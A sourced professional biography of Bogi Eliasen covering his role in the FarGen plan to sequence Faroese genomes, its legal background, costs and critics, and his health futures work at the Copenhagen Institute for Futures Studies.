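# Bogi Eliasen: A Professional Biography

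## Education, early government work and the Faroese background

Bogi Eliasen is a Faroese political scientist who works on health policy, especially the use of genetic and other health data to prevent disease. Since 1 March 2025 he has been Executive Director of the Movement Health Foundation, a Geneva-based non-profit that works on non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease. He became known abroad as the director of FarGen, a plan to sequence the DNA of every citizen of the Faroe Islands. He then spent about eleven years at the independent Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS).

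### Education and first posts

Eliasen comes from the Faroe Islands and studied political science and international law at Aarhus University in Denmark. *Bogi Eliasen*, a Robert Bosch Academy fellow profile last updated in July 2026, also lists executive education at Harvard Kennedy School, as does HTAi's *Speakers*, the speaker list of a 2025 conference on health technology assessment. Biographies from 2020 and 2023 mention only Aarhus, so the Harvard course may have come later in Eliasen's career, though the older texts may have left it out.

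Eliasen's earliest employers on record are two branches of the Faroese administration, business affairs and foreign affairs. He also advised politicians, public bodies and private companies. MyData's *Bogi Eliasen*, written for a 2020 conference on personal data, describes this consulting as taking place "over the last 20 years". The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Bogi Eliasen* raised the figure to 25 in 2023, in nearly the same words. These figures suggest that he started around 1998 to 2000, but the estimate is rough. The same sentence also appears in the biography from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS), so the texts can hardly be counted as independent sources, and the total includes his years at FarGen and CIFS.

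None of these biographies gives his years of study, his degree or his job title in either administration. They also don't mention any training in medicine or genetics. The Star Tribune's *Faroe Islands push to decipher every citizen's DNA* (2013), a Bloomberg News report, describes Eliasen as "a political scientist who has become a fixture at genetic conferences worldwide".

### What sequencing means

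A person's genome is all of their hereditary material. It consists of DNA, a long molecule built from four chemical units abbreviated A, T, G and C. One set of human chromosomes contains about three billion of these units, and each person has two sets, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a particular product, usually a protein.

Whole-genome sequencing reads the order of nearly all the letters in a person's DNA, while exome sequencing reads only the small part that codes for proteins. According to the research paper *FarGen*, the appeal of exome sequencing is that it finds rare and functionally important variants cost-effectively.

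Raw sequencing data needs much more work before a doctor can use it. The Faroese Ministry of Health's *Útgreinan av lóggávuni á humangenomøkinum í Føroyum* (2015), a review of the islands' law on human genomes, explains that a sequencing run yields roughly a billion short fragments, like the loose pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. Someone must assemble the fragments, compare the result with a reference genome and interpret the differences, some of which nobody has seen before.

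A biobank stores biological samples, such as blood or tissue, for research or testing. Personalised health, a constant theme of Eliasen's later work, means using genetic and other health data to fit prevention and treatment to the individual. For example, a doctor might check a patient's genome before prescribing a drug to see whether the drug is likely to cause side effects.

### Why the Faroe Islands

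The Faroe Islands are 18 islands between Scotland and Iceland with a little over 50,000 inhabitants. They belong to the Danish kingdom but have their own parliament, the Løgting, whose 33 members pass bills in three readings, as Trap Faroe Islands' *Politics and plans on the Faroe Islands* describes. The Faroes make some of their own health laws. The Faroese Parliament's *Comments and Legislative History of Parliamentary Act No. 62* (2005) traces the power to legislate on genetic research to the law on the hospital system, and finds nothing in the Home Rule Act that prevents such legislation. The islands could therefore write their own rules for genetic research, although Danish laws extended to the Faroes still governed patients' rights and research ethics.

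Geneticists are interested in the Faroese because they are a founder population, descended from a small number of settlers and expanded with little immigration. Most of the settlers came from Scandinavia and the British Isles, from about the ninth century. *SNP heterozygosity, relatedness and inbreeding of whole genomes from the isolated population* puts the population at about 4,000 from 1320 to 1820, before it grew to its present size. In such a small population, a variant that is very rare elsewhere can become common by chance alone. Researchers can then find it in enough people to link it to a disease.

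The same history is also visible in individual genomes. When a person's parents share a recent ancestor, the two copies of a stretch of DNA may be identical. In *Faroese whole genomes provide insight into ancestry and recent selection*, Hamid, Mortensen and colleagues (2026) measured such stretches in 40 islanders. Stretches longer than a million letters totalled about 82.5 million letters per person, against 63.9 million in a comparison group of Finns, who are themselves a standard example of a founder population. The total across all lengths was no higher than in other Europeans, which points to a more recent or stronger narrowing of the Faroese population.

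The Faroe Islands suited genetic research because of their records as well as their isolation. According to the parliament's comments on the 2005 law, other isolated societies offer equally good genetics but often lack well-documented diagnoses, whereas Faroese doctors had kept careful patient records for as long as the public health service had existed. Researchers could also use church books and land registers to reconstruct families over several centuries. By about 2012 the islands had a digital health system and a public digital family tree reaching back 200 years, according to ScienceNordic's *Sequencing the genome of an entire population*. A researcher who can link each person's sample, diagnosis and place in the family tree can look for the DNA that affected relatives share and healthy relatives lack.

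Eliasen based his case more on this combination than on the islands' isolation. He told ScienceNordic that the Faroes were compact and homogenous, had plenty of health data and already had a genetics law, and were "the only suitable place in the world" to test the technology under controlled conditions. This was a promotional claim, and the parliament's own comments undercut it. In them, the parliament ranked Iceland alongside the Faroes for research of this kind and conceded that the islands had "but little expertise" in the sciences involved. Hank Greely, who directs a centre for law and the biosciences at Stanford, found it hard to say why the Faroes should be chosen, but saw no objection if the islanders were enthusiastic and could find the money.

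### The deCODE proposal and the 2005 act

deCODE Genetics, a US-registered company based in Iceland, had seen the same attractions years earlier. It set out in the late 1990s to find disease genes and develop drugs using the DNA and records of whole populations. Accounts of what it wanted from the Faroes differ. Borrell's *Faroe Islands Aim to Sequence Genes of Entire Country* describes a biobank covering the entire population and says the government turned the company down in the late 1990s. ScienceNordic reports that the company wanted to use the islanders as a control population for comparison. The Star Tribune reports that parliament refused an unnamed Icelandic company "ten years ago", which would put the refusal around 2003. All three are journalists' summaries written long after the event, so the exact date and terms remain uncertain. They agree that the proposal failed and that legal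 protection for genetic data followed. ScienceNordic and Borrell both present the law as a result of the dispute.

The law's reasoning fits that reading. In its comments, the Faroese Parliament argued that it would harm the country's interests if a foreign enterprise went directly to individuals and then obtained their information from the health service, even with the approval of the ethics committee and the data protection board. The *Parliamentary Act No. 62 on Human Genetics Research*, dated 17 May 2005 in the official translation, therefore created a public monopoly. Anyone who wants to do genetic research on the tissue of people registered in the islands must have a contract with a single public body, which the translation calls the National Human Genetics Resource Centre. The centre opened in 2006 and is better known as the Genetic Biobank, or Ílegusavnið in Faroese.

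The Genetic Biobank keeps separate registers for tissue samples, diagnoses and family relationships. The diagnosis register holds standard disease codes and findings from the samples, but no free-text patient notes. Each person has the same encrypted code in all three registers, and the encryption takes place outside the Genetic Biobank, so that its staff can link a sample to a diagnosis and a family without handling names.

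The health service and the archives may transfer diagnoses and family data to the Genetic Biobank without asking the people concerned. A research project may use the data only after the Faroese Scientific Ethics Committee has approved it and the participants have given informed consent. However, the act lets the Genetic Biobank itself consult the diagnosis and family registers for statistics and for preparing contracts. A clinician from the Faroese health service handles all contact with participants. The Genetic Biobank pays the clinician, who must be financially independent of the project. The act also forbids discrimination on the basis of hereditary traits, requires genetic counselling with tests for hereditary disease, and sets a maximum penalty of three years in prison.

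The act allowed for commercial genetics. Parliament expected pharmaceutical companies to come, and several parties had already asked for access. The comments estimate the minimum start-up cost at 8.5 million Danish kroner, including three million to digitise family records from 1800 onwards. After about a year, access fees and a share of any profits from research projects were supposed to fund the whole operation. The islands had rejected letting a company hold the data on its own terms. In Iceland, the Supreme Court ruled against the deCODE health database in November 2003, and the company declared bankruptcy in 2009.

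Eliasen's biographies do not mention any role for him in the deCODE debate or in drafting the act, but FarGen later depended on both the law and the institution. By August 2015 the Faroese Ministry of Health had counted 32 genetic research projects under way at the Genetic Biobank. Its review also found a weakness that the drafters had not had to face in 2005. They had relied on anonymous data, but a genome sequence without a name attached can still be traced to a person's name and address, and removing names offers less protection as projects read more of the genome.

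### Carnitine transport defect

A series of sudden deaths made most islanders aware of how genetics affected them. People with carnitine transport defect, also known as primary carnitine deficiency, lose carnitine in their urine because of a faulty transporter. Carnitine carries long-chain fatty acids into the part of the cell that burns them for energy, so without enough of it the cells run short of fuel. Many patients notice only fatigue or nothing at all, but in some the heart stops without warning.

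Borrell tells of a 21-year-old man who had years of seizures and exhaustion that local doctors could not explain. Danish doctors identified his condition in August 2008, but he died of cardiac arrest the day before he was to collect his first prescription. A third cousin died afterwards. Abrahamsen, Lund and Rasmussen (2023), in *Patients with primary carnitine deficiency treated with L‐carnitine*, trace the public outcry to the 2009 death of a young woman who had also just been diagnosed and had not yet begun treatment.

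The health ministry responded with voluntary screening, which peaked in 2010. Borrell reports that some 30,000 people, about three-fifths of the population, gave blood to the Genetic Biobank; the scientific study of the programme covers 26,462. About one person in 300 had the disorder, the highest rate reported anywhere. The review *Disorders of mitochondrial long-chain fatty acid oxidation and the carnitine shuttle* gives a rate of one in 40,000 newborns for Japan, which makes the Faroese rate roughly 130 times as high. The Star Tribune's claim that the disorder is "1,000 times more common" in the Faroes than in the rest of the world looks like an exaggeration.

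Genetic analysis of islanders who had died suddenly before age 45 found 13 with the disorder, ten of them female. All 13 had inherited the same mutation from both parents. Shortly before they died, several had also taken antibiotics containing pivalic acid, which removes carnitine from the body. The islands have since banned or strictly limited those drugs.

Patients take carnitine tablets at least three times a day. Abrahamsen and colleagues followed 139 patients for an average of 11 years. Four died, aged 48 to 86, of lung disease, heart disease or cancer, which the researchers did not attribute to the disorder. Among the 83 adults who answered a questionnaire, about 70% recalled symptoms before treatment and a third still had some. Two-thirds reported side effects, most often a fishy body odour, abdominal pain or diarrhoea. The study had no untreated comparison group, but the contrast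 with the earlier deaths is hard to explain unless the treatment works. The islands now test all newborns for the disorder.

Eliasen cited the disorder as a reason to expect public support for FarGen, since it had taught people why knowledge of their genomes mattered. The disorder is not a strong argument for sequencing everyone, because the screening programme's blood carnitine test, which is far simpler than reading a genome, was enough to find the patients and treat them.

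Sequencing could also be useful to healthy people. The disorder is recessive, so a child falls ill only after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. If one person in 300 has two faulty copies and couples form at random, the share of faulty copies in the population is the square root of 1/300, or about 5.8%, and roughly one islander in nine carries a single faulty copy. A mother of affected twin daughters told the Star Tribune that she supported FarGen because it would help identify couples at risk of having a child with the disorder.

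## The plan to sequence every Faroese citizen, and what became of it

Eliasen traced the idea of FarGen to a conference trip, which he described in the Faroese popular science magazine Frøði in 2013. In September 2008, he went to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research centre near New York, to hear about sequencing individual people's genomes. He co-presented a weekly radio programme at the time and wanted to interview James Watson, who had described the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953. Eliasen's wife, who trained as a geneticist, had met Watson there on a summer course, which gave Eliasen a way to approach him. Watson agreed to ten minutes and talked for an hour. He thought the Faroes especially interesting for genetics, and Eliasen later credited that conversation with much of FarGen's network abroad.

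A project followed, supported by the National Hospital, the university and the ministry for trade and industry. Sigurð Vang took part for the Genetic Biobank and Pál Weihe for the department of occupational medicine and public health. Eliasen had already been talking to both men about taking Faroese genetic research further. He wrote that genetics had never been his professional strength and never would be, but that he knew about institutions, laws, and how domestic and international politics affect each other.

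### Eliasen's post at the Ministry of Health

By 2011 FarGen was a government project. When the islands announced it that autumn, Fox News called Eliasen a program manager at the health department. Dark Daily (2013), a news site for medical laboratories, called him program director at the Ministry of Health, and he signed an August 2013 article as FarGen's director. In Faroese he used the more modest title of project manager. Weihe led the team, whose other members were two researchers, Maria Skaalum Petersen and Jónrit Halling. The team's job was to draw up the long-term sequencing plan, build a secure data system, find partners abroad and raise the money. The permanent secretaries of four ministries (health, trade and industry, culture, and fisheries) formed the steering group.

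Eliasen did much of his work abroad. He began touring conferences in 2009, Borrell reports. He also gathered a board of scientific advisers, including Paul Flicek of the European Bioinformatics Institute, which holds Europe's largest genetic databases, and James Lupski, who had interpreted Watson's genome in 2007. In 2011 Eliasen returned to the Cold Spring Harbor conference as a speaker and, with Watson in the front row, presented FarGen publicly outside the islands for the first time.

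### How the system would work

The team planned to offer sequencing to every islander but to sequence only those who consented. Volunteers would give blood, a laboratory would sequence their DNA, and the Genetic Biobank would store the result. Eliasen gave his own sample in the summer of 2012 because he wanted to be among the first to show that he believed in the approach.

The next step was to attach each genome to the person's electronic health file. Eliasen explained in Deutsche Welle's *DNA sequencing* (2011) that a doctor who suspected a problem with a known genetic cause would have to send the Genetic Biobank a specific request to check for it, rather than browse the genome freely.

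This rule would have protected privacy and spared patients some unwelcome discoveries. It would also have made a stored genome less useful to healthy people, since a doctor has little reason to ask about a disease that nobody suspects. Yet ScienceNordic listed preventive treatment for hereditary disease among the planned uses. A family history of illness could prompt a doctor to ask, but someone without one would get no warning.

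In *Far Off Genomics*, Eliasen (2013) wrote that the project would set up a sequencing centre in the islands and develop software to help doctors use genetic findings in their daily work. Schools would teach genetics as part of other subjects from first grade through high school. Eliasen also hoped to have a Faroese reference genome by the end of 2013. Such a reference shows which variants are common in the islands, so that doctors don't mistake a harmless local variant for a rare and suspicious one.

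Vang, by then director of the National Hospital, also hoped that FarGen would bring in expertise and equipment that patients flew hours to reach. He told Bloomberg that the hospital wanted to do as much as it could at home.

### Changing targets and costs

All versions of the plan started with a pilot, but its size, the deadline and the price kept changing.

| Date | Target | Estimated cost | Source |
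|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | 100 people that year, then 1,000, then everyone within five years | 257 million kroner ($47 million) | Fox News |
| 2012 | 100 people, then 5,000 by the end of 2013, then everyone, including newborns | €270,000–400,000 | ScienceNordic |
| About 2012–13 | 1,000 people in a pilot lasting about a year | $50 million for the full project | Borrell |
| March 2013 | Everyone, in about ten years | Up to $100 million | Star Tribune |
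| August 2013 | 1,000 people by mid-2014; no date for the rest | None given | Eliasen |

The 2011 budget of about €35 million depended on a steep fall in sequencing prices. Khan (2011), in *Sequencing everyone in the Faroe Islands*, calculated that it came to $940 a person and assumed that the planners had allowed for cheaper sequencing in later years. They must have, because a genome still cost a little under €3,000 in 2012. At that price, 50,000 genomes would have cost nearly €150 million, more than four times the budget.

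By March 2013 Eliasen had roughly doubled his estimates of both the cost and the time. His new upper estimate of the cost was $2,000 a person. None of the reports explains the increase, but the new figure may have covered more than sequencing.

ScienceNordic's funding figure, equivalent to about two to three million kroner, is too small to cover the whole project. It may refer only to the first pilot, since it would have bought roughly 100 genomes at the 2012 price. It could also be a conversion error, because a figure 100 times larger would be 200 to 300 million kroner, a range that includes the 2011 budget of 257 million. The article doesn't show which explanation is correct.

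The proposed funding was far smaller than any estimate of the full cost. Prime Minister Kaj Leo Holm Johannesen, who said he would like to be one of the first people sequenced, proposed contributing 12 million kroner (about $2 million), or 2% of Eliasen's upper estimate. At the 2012 price, this would have paid for about 540 genomes, with nothing left for staff, storage or interpretation.

The timetable was also optimistic. In March 2013 the Star Tribune reported that the islands would have a sequencer running within three months and the first results in the databank by the end of the year. Five months later Eliasen was aiming for 1,000 people by mid-2014. In the five-year plan of 2011, reaching 1,000 people had been only the second stage.

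### Objections and replies

Helen Wallace, head of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, told Deutsche Welle it was no longer credible that a genome could predict heart disease, cancer or diabetes in time to treat people before they fell ill, except in some specific circumstances. The organisers replied that because the islands were isolated, researchers might find new patterns by connecting genomes with older records. Eliasen pointed to the islands' digital records and to family trees that in some cases went back to 1650.

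That was a good argument for research, but it did not answer Wallace's doubt about predictions for individual patients. Long family trees do not make a weak prediction reliable. Flicek, speaking for the project, also said that most diseases were exactly as common in the Faroes as elsewhere in Europe, so the islands had no obvious advantage in predicting the common diseases that Wallace named. Carnitine transport defect was the sort of exception she allowed for, but a simpler blood test had already identified people with it.

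The PHG Foundation, a British health policy group, argued in an October 2011 report that Britain's National Health Service had no obligation to sequence all its patients. Anna Pokorska-Bocci of the foundation thought it was too early to use whole genomes in national health care and wanted to start with targeted tests for diseases such as breast and lung cancer.

Deutsche Welle printed no direct reply from FarGen, but Flicek's comments to Borrell came close to one. He did not expect immediate scientific breakthroughs. In the short term, he said, people should see FarGen as an experiment in clinical care, which would help doctors choose drugs and doses and advise patients on prevention. On this view, the lack of experience was a reason to begin. Eliasen made a similar argument to the Star Tribune, saying that the genome era was coming "whether we like it or not" and asking what people could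 use it for.

Other critics worried about what would happen after sequencing. James Evans, a geneticist at the University of North Carolina, warned that the project was certain to find mutations that predispose to severe diseases that cannot be treated or prevented. Hank Greely of Stanford expected interpretation and genetic counselling to cost hundreds of millions of dollars on top of the $50 million for sequencing. Someone would also have to decide which findings to disclose, at what age, and how often to reanalyse a genome as knowledge improved. The requirement for a specific request dealt with part of this problem, but the planners still needed rules for the rest.

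In the Faroes, the former member of parliament Runa Sivertsen complained that there had been virtually no national discussion of the project and that people didn't know about it, though she thought it might well be a good thing. She led a patients' group for glycogen storage disease, an inherited disorder with a subtype that is more common in the Faroes than anywhere else known.

### The end of Eliasen's time at FarGen

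Some public discussion took place in the autumn of 2013. On 19 and 20 September FarGen held its second annual conference, with just over 100 participants, more than half of them Faroese. According to Frøði (2014), Watson was too ill to attend, and the organisers showed a recorded interview with him. On 2 November two learned societies and the university held an open meeting on the ethics of genetic testing. About 100 people came to hear and question speakers including a Norwegian professor of medical ethics, the director of the Genetic Biobank and Eliasen.

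That meeting is the last dated event at which Eliasen appears as FarGen's project manager. He joined CIFS in 2014. His biographies and the Faroese documents on FarGen do not give the exact date he left the project or his reason for leaving.

In December 2013 the health minister, Karsten Hansen, appointed a working group to examine whether the law adequately protected people who had their genomes tested. It had nine members, including the director of the Genetic Biobank but not Eliasen. The group had to consider questions similar to the critics', about people's right to decide for themselves and health workers' duty to report findings they came across by accident.

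In a review published by the Faroese Ministry of Health in August 2015, the group raised the ethical concern that uncertain information about risk could make healthy people ill with worry. People who did not want to know about a hereditary disease might also learn of it because a relative had taken a test. The group questioned whether parents should be able to have a child's genome tested, since the child might later prefer not to know. In many cases it recommended further study before any change in the law, because it had little time and found the consequences hard to foresee.

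FarGen had still not started collecting samples. The ministry expected to launch it shortly, with 1,500 samples from a broad selection of islanders in the first round. The ministry planned to store the data as unassembled fragments, which doctors could not use. The project had become a research collection, and its immediate plans no longer included the promised genome in every health file.

### The collection of 2016 to 2018

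Recruitment ran from 19 September 2016 to 5 February 2018. The project paper *FarGen* reports that 1,541 people joined, slightly more than the ministry had planned and about 3% of the population. Anyone aged 18 or over could volunteer if they lived in the islands or had Faroese ancestry. Participants signed up online, through the project's coordinator or at local information meetings, then gave 20 millilitres of blood and filled in a questionnaire about their health and lifestyle. The Faroese and Danish governments, the Faroese Research Council and the Betri Foundation paid for the work.

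The volunteers came from every part of the islands, but they were not a random sample. Women made up 61.5% of them, the average age was about 48, and roughly half reported an illness. Researchers will need to correct for this if they use the collection to estimate how common a disease is. The collection is better suited to comparing people with and without a given condition.

Researchers have been able to apply for access to the collection since January 2019. By 2021 they were using it to study hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, inflammatory bowel disease and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The project planned to recruit more people that autumn and hoped eventually to reach 5,000, a tenth of the population. In 2012 Eliasen had expected to sequence that many by the end of 2013.

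The first whole genomes from the collection came from a much smaller group. Hamid and colleagues wanted 40 people who together represented the whole country and were as distantly related as possible. They used the public family register to place all 1,541 volunteers in a single family tree, removed those with incomplete records and then thinned out close relatives until 332 remained. They chose five to eight of these from each of six dialect regions, and the FarGen laboratory in the islands sequenced their DNA.

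The 40 genomes contained 35 variants that probably affect how a gene works and that did not appear in the Finnish and northern European comparison groups. Thirteen of them cut a protein short. The most common made up 6.25% of the copies of its gene in the sample. The variants are useful leads for research on diseases that are unusually common in the Faroes, but their frequencies are rough estimates because the sample included only 40 people. The study also found about equal ancestry from Celtic-related and Viking-related populations, which probably mixed before they settled the islands.

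eLife, the journal that published the study, identified its co-first author Iman Hamid as a scientist at Variant Bio, a company in Seattle. The journal's summary calls the work a pilot phase. This sits oddly with the earlier history, since Medical Xpress (2011) had reported in October 2011 that a project to sequence 100 adults was already under way. If Hamid and colleagues are right that theirs were the first whole genomes from FarGen, the earlier pilot produced none that the present project counts.

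The health ministry, Heilsu- og innlendismálaráðið, returned to the medical half of the sequencing plan in *Persónlagað medisin í Føroyum* (2019), a plan for personalised medicine. It noted that FarGen had originally been meant to serve patients as well as research. It also found that the 2005 act covered only research, so parliament would have to amend it before the Genetic Biobank could handle genomes for treatment. The system of doctors' requests that Eliasen described in 2011 would therefore have required this amendment.

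In the 2019 plan, the ministry also estimated the cost of clinical use. It expected that in five years, sequencing 500 people a year would cost one million kroner out of a total of about five million. Storage would cost two million, and a clinical geneticist and a data specialist would together cost 1.8 million. Greely's figures were on a different scale, but he had been right that reading DNA would be the cheaper part.

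Researchers have since returned to drug treatment, one of the uses that Flicek had stressed. *0359 FarGen-PGx*, an entry in the Faroese research database pure.fo, describes a project to study why patients respond differently to the same drug by combining FarGen's genetic data with medicine records.

### Who started FarGen, and was it the first?

Biographies of Eliasen date FarGen to 2009, but according to its 2021 project paper, the Genetic Biobank initiated it in 2016. The earlier date is roughly right for the plan. Eliasen placed its origins in late 2008 and was promoting the idea abroad the following year. Medical Xpress also traced FarGen to a 2009 project that looked for carriers of carnitine transport defect. The details of that report need caution, however, because it claims that a quarter of islanders carry the faulty gene, more than twice the share that the screening results imply.

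The date of 2016 fits the collection of samples, but FarGen as a whole started earlier. The ministry was already using the name for the planned collection in 2015, and in 2019 it treated FarGen as a continuation of the original project. Weihe was also involved in both periods. He led the team in 2013 and appears among the creators of the collection in the 2021 paper, which does not name Eliasen. Eliasen has a good claim to be an initiator of FarGen, together with Weihe and Vang, but mostly other people built the existing collection.

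The biography from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies credits Eliasen with "the first population genome project", but the company deCODE began its work in Iceland earlier and produced results sooner. The Genomics Education Programme's *State of the nation*, an article for health workers in England's National Health Service, describes how the company sequenced 2,636 Icelanders and combined their genomes with genetic and family data from more than 100,000 others to infer much of the DNA of people it had never sequenced. At that point nobody had sequenced an entire population, and the article called FarGen's progress "unclear".

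The claim is more plausible if it refers only to the ambition, since FarGen may well have been the first national plan to offer every citizen whole-genome sequencing as part of public health care. Khan had made the same distinction in October 2011, days after the announcement, when he warned that the Faroes would not necessarily be the first to reach the goal just because they were the first to set it.

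## Health work at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, 2014 to 2025

Speaking at a health conference in Austria on 26 September 2024, Eliasen explained his 2014 move from genomics to CIFS on *Mehr Einsatz Wagen*, the podcast of BPI, a German pharmaceutical industry association. He said FarGen had taught him that no single discipline could change the world by itself. He had also seen "a lot of potential getting lost" because regulators, decision-makers and the public were not ready for technology that specialists knew was coming. CIFS offered him a way to work across countries and with public, private and philanthropic partners. His account does not explain why he moved when he did, before FarGen had collected its samples.

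### What the institute does

Thorkil Kristensen, a former Danish finance minister who had also led the OECD, founded CIFS in 1969. According to Eliasen, Kristensen wanted a think tank that depended on neither the state nor business. CIFS is a non-profit that owns itself and has other organisations as members. It also sells advice to clients that include some of the world's largest companies. It is therefore independent in its ownership, but companies can still pay for its work on subjects in which they have an interest, and several did so in health.

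Futures studies explores several possible futures rather than trying to predict one. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies starts from megatrends, which are broad changes such as globalisation or an ageing population. Its 2018 slides, *Reciprocity. How to Enable a Healthier World*, list 14 megatrends and describe them as lasting at least 10 to 15 years, though not necessarily developing in a straight line. The institute's staff then pick out what is both important and uncertain, and build scenarios around it. Each scenario is a plausible account of how things might turn out, and decision-makers can check whether their plans would work in more than one of them.

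Eliasen preferred to start with a future people would like to live in and work backwards, a method called backcasting. If the goal is set for 2035, the group asks what the last step before it would be, then the step before that, until it reaches the present. He thought 70 or 80% agreement on the goal was enough, because people who share a goal treat a conflict as a problem to solve. The fairest test of such work is whether anyone acts on it, since a desirable scenario cannot prove false as a forecast can.

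### Associated partner and director of health

Eliasen was an associated partner at the institute before he became its Director of Health. Roche's *Health Experts Call for Urgent Digitisation and Personalisation of Healthcare* gives the earlier title in its account of a health index launch where he moderated a panel. The press release is undated, but it gives company figures for 2018 and the conference that hosted the launch takes place each autumn, so the launch was probably in 2019. By 10 December 2020, MyData was listing him as Director of Health. Speaker pages from 2022 and 2023 at ISPOR, a society for health economics, still call him an associated partner, but they repeat old text.

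On 28 February 2025 the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (2025) announced that Aron Szpisjak would take over the health team the next day. Szpisjak had worked under Eliasen as a senior adviser. Eliasen left to run the Movement Health Foundation but stayed on at the institute as a fellow. The Sciana Network's *Fellows in Focus* (2025), a newsletter for health leaders, confirmed both changes on 3 March.

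### The Nordic Health 2030 workshops

Nordic Health 2030 is the best documented of Eliasen's projects at CIFS. It began with the question of what the most sustainable Nordic health system would look like in 2030 and how to get there. Eliasen's biographies credit him with initiating the process. However, the project's funder, Nordic Innovation, an intergovernmental body that supports Nordic business, writes in *Nordic Health 2030 Movement* that it initiated the process and CIFS facilitated it. Both could be true if Eliasen proposed the idea and Nordic Innovation commissioned it, but the project page does not mention him.

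More than 30 decision-makers took part. Eliasen's colleague Larsen, in the 2019 talk *Futures Literacy from a Health Perspective*, names the World Health Organization (WHO) as a "bridging partner". The Finnish innovation fund Sitra and Sweden's eHealth Agency were also involved. Most participants came from the established health system, and Larsen reports that they accepted top-down change would not be enough.

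Before the first meeting, CIFS listed 77 "wicked problems", meaning problems with many causes, no clear solution and no single body responsible. The staff sorted these into 16 groups, the participants ranked the groups, and CIFS kept the top 12. A growing divide between the health system and the individual citizen ranked first. The failure to move from treating sickness to maintaining health ranked second, followed by poor incentives and a rising burden of disease.

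Five workshops followed between 24 January and 20 May 2019. In Stockholm the group discussed the problems and the values that the Nordic countries share, such as trust and openness. In Copenhagen and Oslo it worked on themes, dilemmas and a model of a sustainable health system, and in Helsinki it worked on principles. The last workshop, at the UN's offices in Copenhagen, covered a spending target and a plan for a public movement.

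CIFS had settled much of the content beforehand. In slides from October 2018, three months before the Stockholm workshop, it called for a move from "incident based sick care" to continuous health care and described the data system that the project later adopted. The participants' agreement shows that senior people in Nordic health care found these ideas acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that a group would have reached them on its own.

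### The proposals

The most concrete proposal was the "5/5 aspiration". In 2017 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden together spent 0.3% of GDP on preventive health care and 10.2% on treating the sick. The group hoped that prevention and treatment would each receive 5% by 2030. Total spending would barely change, but prevention's share of GDP would grow almost 17-fold and treatment's would roughly halve. Larsen's slides also call better treatment "a high priority", which is hard to reconcile with a cut of that size in little more than a decade as the population ages.

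CIFS later softened the target. In *Health As A Societal Pillar*, an undated editorial, Eliasen called it the "50/50 approach" and counted secondary and tertiary prevention as well as primary. Primary prevention stops a disease from starting, secondary prevention catches it early, and tertiary prevention limits the damage once a patient has it. Much of the ordinary care of people with diabetes or heart disease could count as tertiary prevention, so the new wording makes the target far easier to reach. It also makes the target harder to check, because the result depends on how a government classifies its spending.

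The group also proposed that individuals, organisations and societies continuously exchange health data, and that people use the results to avoid illness. CIFS first called this system "humanomics" and later the Humanome data model. Health providers would earn money for preventing disease. Under a "new social contract", everyone would be expected to contribute and nobody would be left behind. The group also wanted citizens to learn to look after their own health, in the tradition of the Nordic folk high schools, which teach adults without exams.

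### What followed in the Nordic countries

The first results were publications and a network. CIFS wrote Nordic Innovation's *Nordic Health 2030 Magazine*, which set out the vision. CIFS also invited the public to join the Nordic Health 2030 Movement as members or more active "ambassadors". Nordic Innovation now lists the project as closed.

Larsen also claims a "WHO endorsement" in the slides, but the text under that heading only describes common ground between the project and WHO's own principles, and suggests that the group's manifesto could go into a European roadmap for digital health "if agreed". As CIFS words it, this is an offer to discuss the idea rather than a decision by WHO.

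Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, gave 339,460 Swedish kronor to a second round, which ran from May to December 2023. Vinnova's *Nordic Health 2030 From What to How* describes another five workshops, along with interviews and desk research, which led to four scenarios and 22 planned actions. The actions included cooperation with WHO and the OECD and work on the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health records. The project members wrote this description, and Vinnova notes that its editors did not review it.

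Eliasen said on the podcast that CIFS builds such scenarios by choosing the main uncertainties as axes and combining them. In the latest Nordic round, one axis was the choice between a system that offers the most advanced treatment and one that concentrates on prevention, and another was the choice between commercial and public control. The participants rejected the second axis because they wanted a mixture, so CIFS had to find a different one. Eliasen also acknowledged that a system designed to help the many may produce fewer of the specialised breakthroughs that win Nobel prizes, a drawback the 2019 material does not mention.

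CIFS published a 30-page report on the second round in 2024. Neither the funders nor CIFS names a law, a health budget or a service that changed because of Nordic Health 2030. In his editorial, Eliasen wrote that the major players in health care probably agreed on the direction, but that "not much has been done yet".

### Indices and reports with company funding

Eliasen's team also compared countries' health systems, usually with money from drug companies. He sat on the expert panel of FutureProofing Healthcare, whose European index compared 30 countries on 57 measures in five categories: access, health status, innovation, quality and resilience. Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries scored best. The data came from public sources such as WHO and Eurostat. Roche described the panel as independent.

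The arrangement was less independent than that suggests. According to WARC, a marketing information service, the Swiss drug company Roche appointed the consultancy APCO to create the tool and used it as the basis for meetings with politicians and patient groups. Using public data does not remove the problem, because someone still has to choose what to count. One measure was the share of new medicines that patients can get, which matters to companies that sell them as well as to patients. The share was 86% in Germany and 9% in Latvia.

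A version for 11 health systems in Asia and the Pacific followed in January 2021. It used 27 indicators to measure how ready each system was for personalised care. Singapore came first, ahead of Taiwan and Japan. WorkSmart Asia's *Personalised healthcare plans progressing across APAC* (2021) reports that CIFS coordinated the accompanying white paper.

The Respiratory Health Initiative was closer to CIFS's own work. The institute developed an index for severe asthma and then one for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition that makes breathing difficult and is the third leading cause of death worldwide. The drug companies Sanofi and Regeneron gave what CIFS calls "unrestricted support", and CIFS says it did the research and wrote the recommendations independently.

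The *COPD Index Companion Report* (2024), which lists Eliasen first among its team of six, compares 34 countries, only 16 of which had a national strategy for the disease. Countries with more lung specialists had fewer hospital admissions for COPD (a correlation of −0.72), whereas government health spending had almost no relationship with COPD deaths (0.19). The team took this as a sign that how a country divides its health budget may matter more than how large the budget is. That would fit Eliasen's argument, but the team warned that 34 countries are too few for firm conclusions and that these correlations cannot show causes. Countries also record the disease in different ways.

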